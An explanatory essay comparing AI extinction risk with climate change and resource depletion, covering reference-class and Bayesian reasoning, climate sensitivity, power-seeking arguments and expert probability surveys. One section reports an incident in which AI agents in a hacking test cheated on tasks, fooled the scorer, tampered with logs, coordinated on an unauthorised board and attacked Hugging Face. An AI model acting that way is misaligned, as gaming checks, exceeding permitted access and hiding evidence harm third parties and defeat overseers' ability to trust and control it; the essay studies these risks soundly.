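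Hesse's causal rule is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the 12 properties and the thirteenth. But he still wanted a test, writing "Let the experiment be made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that support a probability from those that show only that an idea deserves investigation. An analogy of the second kind could justify research into misalignment without supporting Hubinger's 10%.

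Climate change is one example of a warning that was true before anyone could see the harm, and one example is enough to establish that such a warning may be true. The main inference from climate change is stronger, that because those specialists were right, the AI specialists who now warn of harm are probably right too. This inference fails because the climate warning in 1979 rested on tested physics, and AI researchers have no equivalent.

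The blogger Scott Alexander used climate change in this more modest way. To parody people who dismiss worries about superintelligence because AI does harm now, he imagined someone arguing that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because warming already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader named Eugene Norman objects that warming now and warming later are the same process, whereas today's AI need not lead to superintelligence. But Alexander was offering a counterexample to a pattern of reasoning, which works whether or not the causes match. Norman would be right if Alexander had been predicting that AI's harms will grow as warming's will.

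The argument from resource depletion is that forecasts of exhaustion failed, so the forecast of AI extinction will fail too. The depletion forecasts failed largely because rising prices led people to correct the shortages. AI companies face similar pressure to correct faults that their customers notice, so the argument applies to those faults, but not to faults that an AI system hides.

This inference is stronger if the forecasts failed because people who predict disasters tend to overlook how others will respond. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argues that lessons about human bias can carry over between very different subjects, since they assume only that people are biased in that particular way. Such a bias would be a reason to lower one's estimate of AI risk, though it's unclear by how much. The climate modellers' record is evidence on the other side, since they showed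 no systematic tendency to exaggerate.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test for analogies exists, and thinks each good analogy depends on particular facts. When Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he concluded that they were mountain tops. This was justified because sunlight and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. If Norton is right, an analogy is only as good as people's knowledge of the new case, which is close to what Barnett says. However, scientists have often found analogies useful before they knew the underlying facts, as Franklin did.

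### The reference class problem

A comparison class seems more rigorous than an analogy because it comes with a count. But somebody has to decide what to count.

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rate is high among smokers and low among marathon runners. The insurer could look only at marathon runners who smoke, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate, and narrowing the class further by job and family history would eventually leave only her. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the *reference class problem*. They used to treat it mainly as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that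 treats probability as a person's degree of belief. Calling p(doom) a personal judgement therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

An insurer can tolerate this problem because it has thousands of customers and can check its predictions against actual deaths. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning. Its proposed methods reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for a single case, which is what extinction by AI would be.

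Online forums use the term *reference class tennis* for arguments in which each side picks the comparison class that suits it and rejects the other side's. In one exchange, a writer classed belief in the *singularity*, a point at which technology such as superhuman AI would transform the world, with other beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil. He said that such beliefs had never come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, replied that the writer's scepticism belonged with beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which have an equally poor record. Other readers offered the Industrial Revolution as a new world that did arrive, but none of these comparisons taught them anything about AI.

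*Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests trying several reference classes, a remedy he credits to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on the method. If they give similar forecasts, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated AI risk from several comparison classes and got very different results. He found that when a newly capable species arises, it drives on average about 6.7% of other species to extinction. For inventions that once seemed to threaten humanity, his average chance of extinction was 3.9%. For other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, it was about 0.005%. Different ways of combining the classes gave a probability of extinction by 2070 from one in 10,000 to one in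 six. The range for AI taking control of resources that people now have was much higher, at 5% to 60%.

Even these averages depend on Freitas-Groff's judgement, because he gave less weight to classes he found less credible. *Multitudinous outside views* argues more generally that if the choice of outside view is subjective, it may be "inside-views all the way down". Freitas-Groff's reasonable answer to the complaint about tennis is that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low figure. In his results, people who think AI will resemble the arrival of humans among other animals should worry most. He also wants people to treat his figures as a starting point and then adjust.

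### Counting alarms with Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If k out of n past alarms were true, the probability that the next one is true is:

P = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of the n past alarms was true, k is zero and the estimate is 1/(n + 2). That is 1/12, or 8.3%, after ten false alarms and 1/52, or 1.9%, after 50. A sceptic can therefore lower the figure by counting more alarms, and the rule doesn't specify which ones to count. The warnings of Malthus, Jevons and Ehrlich could count as three alarms, as one long alarm about resources, or as none, since they didn't predict extinction.

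The rule assumes that every alarm had the same unknown chance of being true, that AI is one more alarm of the same kind, and that every possible value of that chance is equally likely before looking at the record. With no record, the rule therefore gives 50%. If no alarm has ever been true, all of the 8.3% comes from that starting assumption, and the ten cases have only lowered it from 50%.

Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which starts with more weight on chances near zero and near one. If none of n past alarms was true, the chance that the next one is true is 0.5/(n + 1). That is 4.5% after ten cases and 1.0% after 50, about half of Laplace's figures. Freitas-Groff's results for threatening inventions range from 0.61% to 6.33%, which correspond to about 81 cases and about seven. He counted both single inventions and whole categories of them, so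 the same history can give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

He also reports a check that doesn't depend on any starting assumption. If each threatening invention had a 5.5% chance of ending humanity, people would have about a 1% chance of surviving 81 of them, so the true rate is probably lower. With only seven inventions, the rate would have to be about 49% to make survival that unlikely, so a short list of harmless inventions rules out very little. Both checks also ignore the survivor effect, which is that no one would be alive to record an extinction warning that came true.

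### Weighing a warning with Bayes' rule

Laplace's rule treats an alarm as a case to count. Bayes' rule treats it as evidence, and asks how much more often people warn about real threats than about unreal ones. Imagine 1,000 candidate threats to humanity, of which 1%, or ten, are real. All ten draw warnings, and so do 20% of the 990 unreal ones, which is 198. The probability that a threat is real, given a warning, is:

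P = 10 / (10 + 198) = 4.8%

If people are more easily alarmed and warn about half of the unreal threats, there are 495 false alarms, and the probability that a warning is about a real threat falls to 10/505, or 2.0%.

In the first version, 95% of warnings are false. A long list of failed predictions would be accurate, yet a warning would still make a threat almost five times as likely to be real as it was before. The resulting 4.8% is a high probability for the death of everyone. A record of false alarms justifies less confidence in a warning, but it can't by itself reduce the probability to nearly zero.

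The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of candidate threats are real, and nobody has measured that share. With the same false alarm rate, the result would be 36% if one candidate in ten were real and 0.5% if one in 1,000 were. Estimating the share requires deciding what counts as a candidate threat, which is the reference class problem again. The calculation also treats all warnings as equally reliable. If a panel of well-informed specialists would warn about only 2% of unreal threats, its warning would raise the probability from 1% to about a third. Much of the argument about AI warnings is therefore about whether the people giving them are more like that panel or more like Ehrlich, and neither rule can settle that.

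### When the outside view should yield

*Inside Outside View* summarises the best evidence for the outside view, which comes from experiments on planning. In one, researchers told a group of students to picture how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping. These students expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, which only had to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details had made the forecast worse.

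The economist Robin Hanson concludes that people should forecast the distant future from similar past cases instead of trying to visualise it. This is a serious objection to the inside view of AI risk. Someone who has spent years working out how self-improving AI could lead to extinction may be like the students with the detailed plans, because each new detail makes the story more vivid without making it more likely. The resource forecasts fit Hanson's conclusion, since during many past shortages a person who ignored the details and expected the economy to keep growing would have been right.

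Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works when someone has a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other, as with predicting this Christmas from previous ones. Superintelligence has no such set of past cases, and choosing one of a hundred possible classes for it amounts to choosing the answer. He also points to nuclear weapons and powered flight, which someone relying on precedent would have dismissed. Defenders of the outside view have replied that even these inventions left long-run trends such as economic growth largely unchanged. Extinction would end all such trends, so their reply offers little reassurance about that risk.

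Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he asked them to stop using the phrase because they had begun to apply it to many different kinds of reasoning and to abuse it. Calling a loose analogy an outside view doesn't make it as reliable as the shopping experiments.

Armstrong sensibly argues that the outside view is most useful while people lack a good explanation of what they are predicting, and that they can set it aside once they have one. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Anyone who understands why this happens can also tell where it won't, without needing a list of past failures. A central bank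 can safely aim for a certain level of national output, because no shoe factory gains by faking its sales to shift the total.

The two historical cases suggest that the explanation also needs to have passed some tests. Charney's group relied on physics that others had checked, and did better than anyone who only extrapolated from past temperatures. World3 was also based on a detailed explanation, but that explanation left out prices.

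Nobody has tested a theory of superintelligence on a superintelligence, but researchers can test parts of such a theory on existing systems, for example whether systems rewarded for cheating learn to hide it. Results like these should change people's estimates of extinction risk a good deal, since a starting figure of 2% or 8% is based on so little information about AI.

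## How warming and AI could each lead to extinction

Without a reliable comparison class, people have to judge each threat by working out how it could kill everyone. Scientists understand the early steps well for climate change, and most of the doubt is about the last one, from terrible damage to human extinction. People dispute nearly every step for AI, but the last one is easier to imagine if the earlier ones happen.

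### Emissions, warming and damage

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says the danger from climate change depends on how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage that warming will do. He thinks the outlook for the first two has become less frightening since he wrote *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

Scientists used to work with four standard emissions paths to 2100. On the highest, RCP 8.5, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by then, and many of the direst predictions were based on it. Ord says the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the lowest two, RCP 2.6 and RCP 4.5. That now looks slightly optimistic, because RCP 4.5 leads to about 2.7°C of warming and the United Nations still expects about 2.8°C on current policies. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*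 put the figure at 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) were less willing to give up the highest path, because it most closely matched the world's total emissions up to then. That match is weak evidence about 2100, since the paths had hardly separated by that time, and they acknowledge that cheap renewable energy may end it. Their better argument is that cutting human emissions doesn't guarantee low carbon dioxide levels. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, and drought and fire make the Amazon lose carbon, but models often leave these effects out.

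The second question depends on climate sensitivity. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and feedbacks, such as moister air and changes in cloud, add the rest. If f is the share of the final warming that comes from these feedbacks, the sensitivity S is:

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

When feedbacks supply 50% of the warming, S is 2.4°C. S rises to 3°C at 60%, 4°C at 70%, and 6°C at 80%. Equal increases in the feedback share produce larger and larger increases in warming, which is why scientists found it hard to rule out very high values of S.

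The range for climate sensitivity that Charney's group gave in 1979, 1.5–4.5°C, barely changed for 40 years. The IPCC thought it only about two-thirds likely to contain the true value. That left roughly a one-in-six chance of a higher value, where Ord believed much of the existential risk lay. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95%. It also found a very low sensitivity less likely, but extinction risk depends on the high values.

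Kemp and colleagues say the same IPCC report gives an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the range they quote beside it. If two-thirds of the probability lies between 2.5°C and 4°C and the rest is split evenly above and below that range, only about 17% lies above 4°C, and less above 4.5°C.

Ord points out that people lowered the risk by emitting less than they otherwise would have, whereas the good news about the climate's sensitivity was a discovery that it had probably never been as high as scientists feared.

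He reports no improvement on the third question. Scientists expect less warming than they once feared, but more harm from each degree. The IPCC tracks five "reasons for concern", including extreme weather, threatened ecosystems and abrupt, irreversible changes, and rates how serious each would be at different temperatures. According to Kemp and colleagues, the IPCC's previous assessment rated two of the five risks as very high for warming between 1.2°C and 4.5°C, and its latest rates all five as very high for the same range.

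Someone who knew only Ord's two updates would be too optimistic about the climate, but it is less clear that they would be too optimistic about extinction. The IPCC can rate a risk as very high because coral reefs will die and poor countries will suffer heavy losses, even if the risk doesn't threaten everyone's life. Ord was worried about extreme warming, which has become less likely.

### From catastrophe to extinction

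Kemp and colleagues say researchers have neglected the possibility that warming could kill everyone, though they don't claim it probably will. They give four reasons to take catastrophe seriously. Climate change played a part in the collapse of past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could also strain food supplies, economies and governments so badly that they fail together, much as banks did in 2008. Finally, it could prevent people from recovering from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

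In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. If emissions and population follow a medium-high path, roughly two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070. Only 30 million do now, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In one simulation, the breakup of low cloud banks adds about 8°C of warming, but only when carbon dioxide reaches nearly three times its present level.

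Economists' estimates of the total damage are much less frightening. A model by Takakura and colleagues includes lost harvests, undernourishment, flooding, deaths from heat and several other costs. It estimates that 2.7°C of warming would reduce the world's output in 2100 by about 2%, and that about 4.4°C would reduce it by 5–10%. These losses are relative to a world without climate change, and economists expect people in 2100 to be several times richer than today in either case.

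The model leaves out war and mass migration, so it can't be used to estimate how likely they are. Defenders of such models reply that a war over food requires a shortage, and that the models project only modest shortages. This is reasonable for warming of 2°C or 3°C, but at 6°C economists are extrapolating so far beyond human experience that their figures deserve little trust.

But extinction requires much more than the collapse of governments and trade. People already live in climates as different as Siberia's and Singapore's. If heat made the tropics uninhabitable, some people could probably still farm cooler land nearer the poles. Kemp and colleagues expect famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease to cause most of the deaths, and all four usually leave survivors. They cite Mark Lynas, who wrote in a popular book that 6°C of warming "imperils even the survival of humans as a species",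 but neither Lynas nor Kemp and colleagues describe in detail how the last survivors would die.

One could argue that hardly anyone has looked for ways warming could cause extinction. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 included a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, also stresses the deep uncertainty. More research might reveal a route. Still, the variety of places where people live is evidence that warming alone would leave some alive. It is more plausible that warming would contribute to extinction indirectly, by helping to start a nuclear war or by leaving the survivors of an engineered plague unable to recover.

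### Rebuilding after a collapse

Resource depletion has an even weaker link to extinction. When population falls in World3, fewer people compete for the remaining resources, so the collapse leaves a smaller and poorer population.

A more serious worry is that the survivors might never rebuild. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach with hand tools, and later generations have burned much of the most accessible fuel. In his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, the scientist Lewis Dartnell thought that a second industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult but perhaps not impossible. Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, and water and wind can drive machines. The ruins would also contain refined metal, which is easier to use than ore.

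If the survivors of a collapse never rebuilt civilization, that could be an existential catastrophe even though humans had not gone extinct. Warming would make this failure more likely, because the carbon dioxide would stay in the air long after the power stations had closed, and people would have to restart farming in an unfamiliar climate. The few survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

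### From capable systems to misaligned aims

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070. They appear in slightly different words in a critique by Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*:

1. Companies will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
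3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will continue until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims is about death. Humanity could lose control of its future and still survive, as chimpanzees have, so an argument that AI could cause extinction must also include a reason for the AI to kill everyone and a way for it to do so.

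The first claim depends on how far AI improves. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the feared routes to extinction. Recursive self-improvement would also make the later steps more dangerous, because people would have less time to notice that a system had the wrong aims.

Researchers have seen simple AI systems pursue unintended goals in two main ways. Sometimes the researchers reward the wrong thing. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. At other times the reward is sensible but the agent learns the wrong goal. An agent in a game where it had to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

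Thorstad accepts these examples but doubts that they extend to catastrophic cases. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it treated the end of human control as acceptable. He thinks modern language models understand morality too well for this to be likely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

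That is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does after training has rewarded something else. Ord thinks language models have now been trained on more than enough text about human values, and that the difficulty is making them care about those values.

### Whether almost any goal leads to a bid for power

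An AI might seek power even if its goal sounded harmless. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. For example, a system whose goal is to prove a theorem would benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off before it finishes.

Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show what an AI would do. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even people who want power rarely want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires that many AI agents would seek enough power to put humanity permanently out of control, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

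Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. They defined the power an agent has in a situation s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent could collect from then on by always acting in the best way, and R(s) is the part it receives immediately. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, a situation with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer.

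Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which has one outcome, or enter a room and choose among three others. If each outcome has a different reward, assigned at random, the best one will be in the room three times out of four, so an agent that maximizes reward will usually avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a place an agent can never leave but where it can move among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and the room still has three, the best outcome will be in Dreamland 80% of the time. Taken at face value, the theorem then implies that engineers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would probably see that counting sheep for ever is much like being switched off. If so, the number of outcomes doesn't predict what the agent will do, and it didn't in the first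 example either.

I think the theorem's main weakness is that developers don't assign goals at random. Training makes some goals far more likely than others, so a theorem about most possible goals is weak evidence about the goals training will produce. Thorstad's criticism is strong against the view that nearly all capable AI systems would try to take over. But it doesn't show that training will produce safe goals, and people can find out whether it will only by studying real systems.

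### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

The most revealing case so far is the attack on Hugging Face. Two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

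OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, with each agent in a separate sandbox that should have isolated it from the others. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. According to METR, some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

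The writers in Breakthrough Journal doubt that the agents acted of their own will. They blame the rewards for undetected cheating, as well as the impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and poorly secured sandbox that OpenAI gave the agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the same events "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last.

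These readings conflict less than they seem to. An AI doesn't need volition to be dangerous, and ordinary training can produce aims that developers never intended if it rewards undetected cheating. Breakthrough's explanation therefore supports the claim that misaligned agents are easy to build by accident, although Breakthrough offers it as a reason for calm.

The attack is weaker evidence that AI agents will seek power over people. These agents sought information and access to score well, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Nothing suggests they sought control of anything beyond the test. Hundreds of agents on the message board didn't join the attack. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong also describes an agent that refused to take part after judging that another agent was uploading malicious data. Thorstad could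 fairly cite that agent as acting on its scruples.

The incident also shows how slowly people may notice a failure. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company then contained them. The delay was tolerable because the agents weren't trying to escape permanently.

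Nobody outside OpenAI has fully established the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. If a few badly chosen rewards were responsible, developers can probably fix the problem. If similar behaviour keeps returning after they change the training, there will be much stronger reason to expect misaligned aims in more capable systems.

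### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND study in which he, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by studying nuclear weapons, diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

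Nuclear weapons would not be enough to cause human extinction. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all farmland with radiation. Even if an AI detonated them over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Diseases were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone. To cause extinction, an AI would then have to reach isolated communities and kill any survivors. The team couldn't tell whether this was likely, but couldn't rule it out.

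The third route is extreme global warming. An AI, or anyone else, might make so much of the most potent greenhouse gases that nowhere on Earth stayed cool enough to live in. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but says it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing it.

The Breakthrough writers ask why such an AI couldn't make more warheads instead. RAND could answer that the gases are ordinary industrial chemicals, whereas governments closely guard bomb-grade uranium and plutonium. But the quantities needed support the critics, because production on that scale would be extremely hard to hide. Sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment, is one of the most potent greenhouse gases known. On a rough calculation, it would still take about 180 million tonnes to match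 the warming from a single doubling of carbon dioxide, and the world now emits about 10,000 tonnes a year.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: the aim of doing so, access to important physical systems, a way to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into not stopping it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, thinks RAND should have started with how an AI could take control, not how it could kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. If an AI had taken control in a similar way, nobody could stop it from killing people later, by any method and at any speed.

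The bombing makes conquest look easier than it was, because the German army had already invaded. But the order of events does matter, because an AI needs secrecy only while people can resist. Once it controlled the factories, it could openly make 180 million tonnes of gas, or more warheads.

A population can survive being controlled, as most Dutch people did during the occupation. RAND considers extinction implausible unless someone intends it, which seems right for the three routes its team studied. However, people have unintentionally wiped out many species by ploughing up their habitat. If machines ran their own mines and power stations and kept expanding them, they might do the same to people. People would probably see such an economy coming, though, as Richards and colleagues argued.

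### Speed, warning and recovery

The threats differ in how much time people have to respond and in whether mistakes are reversible. The last column below assumes that a superintelligence seizes control suddenly.

| | Climate change | Resource depletion | Sudden AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Usually decades | Unknown, perhaps very fast |
| Warning | Decades of measurements | Rising prices and poorer ore | Accidents with weaker systems |
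| Reversibility | Partial | Often, through substitutes | Probably none |
| Reaction to countermeasures | No deliberate reaction | No deliberate reaction | It may hide or resist |

Models of Antarctica suggest that about 2°C of warming could make the loss of the western ice sheet inevitable, and that the ice wouldn't regrow even if temperatures returned to today's. But it would take centuries to melt, so people would have time to move away from the coast. They wouldn't have that much time to respond after losing control to a superintelligence.

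The worst warming would also probably come after 2050. If the people who expect superintelligence within a decade or two are right, humanity will face the danger from AI before the worst danger from warming. A safe superintelligence might make carbon dioxide much easier to remove from the air, while a dangerous one would matter far more than the climate of 2100. If they are wrong, the danger from warming is unchanged.

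Remedies for climate change can also be dangerous. Planes could spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, but if a war or an economic collapse stopped the flights, the planet would warm abruptly. Kemp and colleagues note that spraying might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse. Scientists can at least study the effects in advance, because the particles behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But OpenAI's agents tried to alter the evidence of what they had done, so passing a safety test may not show that an AI is safe.

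### AI dangers that build up gradually

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a sudden AI takeover a *decisive* risk and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which each make almost no difference but together change the climate.

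Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock spreads from one system to the next, as the failure of a single power station can black out a whole grid.

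AI could cause simultaneous failures much like those that Kemp and colleagues fear from warming, and the two could make each other worse. For example, a bad harvest would be more dangerous in a country where nobody believed official announcements about food.

Climate change is a good comparison for AI risks that accumulate. In both cases, many organisations contribute, none intends the result, and there is time to notice. Laws against present harms such as fraud and mass surveillance would also reduce the danger of collapse, so people who worry about those harms and people who worry about catastrophe could support many of the same measures. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, while nobody has a similar measure of how far AI has weakened banks or elections. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies.

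Her scenario has the same gap as the climate one, because it ends with the collapse of civilisation, which would probably leave survivors. The AI scenarios that most resemble climate change are therefore among the least likely to kill everyone. A sudden takeover has a clearer route to extinction, but the history of climate change offers much less guidance about it.

The two kinds of risk could also occur together. Years of smaller harms might leave a government too distracted or distrusted to act when an AI system began to escape control. If the government relied on AI for its defence and power supply, it might also be unable to switch the system off.

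## Probability estimates for the two threats and what they rest on

People have estimated the likelihood of both threats despite uncertainty about how either could kill everyone. The best-known figures are Toby Ord's, because in *The Precipice* (2020) he judged both threats on one scale. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 1,000 for climate change and one in ten for unaligned AI. He also gave one in 1,000 for other environmental damage, which includes running out of critical resources, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

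Most other estimates come from groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were specialists in particular risks, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) reports what a separate panel of superforecasters thought about the climate.

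Since 2016, AI Impacts, a Californian research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the most recent panel of AI experts.

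| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century from climate change | 0.1% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | The same, from other environmental damage | 0.1% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | The same, from unaligned AI | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
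| Separate superforecaster panel | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 that would not have happened without climate change | 1% combined |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI expert panel | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
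| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |

The group figures are medians, apart from the climate panel's 1%.

These estimates do not all cover the same outcome. AI Impacts asks about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a researcher could answer 10% while expecting everyone to survive under the control of machines. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction.

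Journalists often omit these details. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is about a third of what natural disasters cost in 2024. The article also gives 3% as the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, but doesn't mention that the superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of that.

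Individuals' figures are even harder to compare. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

### Whether anyone has judged both threats

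The tournament's organisers asked about climate change, but their questions concerned things like temperature and the cost of clean energy. Their published table of extinction risks covers AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters, but not climate change or resource depletion. The superforecasters' median estimate for the total risk of extinction by 2100 was 1%, and their medians for the listed causes add up to about 0.5%. The difference of about half a percentage point is only a rough guide to the risk from everything else, including climate change, because medians don't have to add up.

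Good Judgment's panel answered the climate question directly, but its headline figure of 1% is misleading. Nearly all the forecasts were between 0 and 1%, and the median of these was 0.00055%, or about one in 180,000. One person answered 10%. Superforecasters' median estimate for AI was 0.38%, so comparing medians makes climate change about 700 times less likely than AI to end humanity. This is fairer than using the 1% figure, which would make climate change look more likely than AI to do so. Even so, the two medians come from different people answering different questions, and the climate question was broader because it counted a nuclear war or an engineered plague that warming had helped cause.

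In the institute's 2026 survey, experts estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from AI and from any cause, but not from climate change alone. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%, and all other causes, including climate change, make up the rest.

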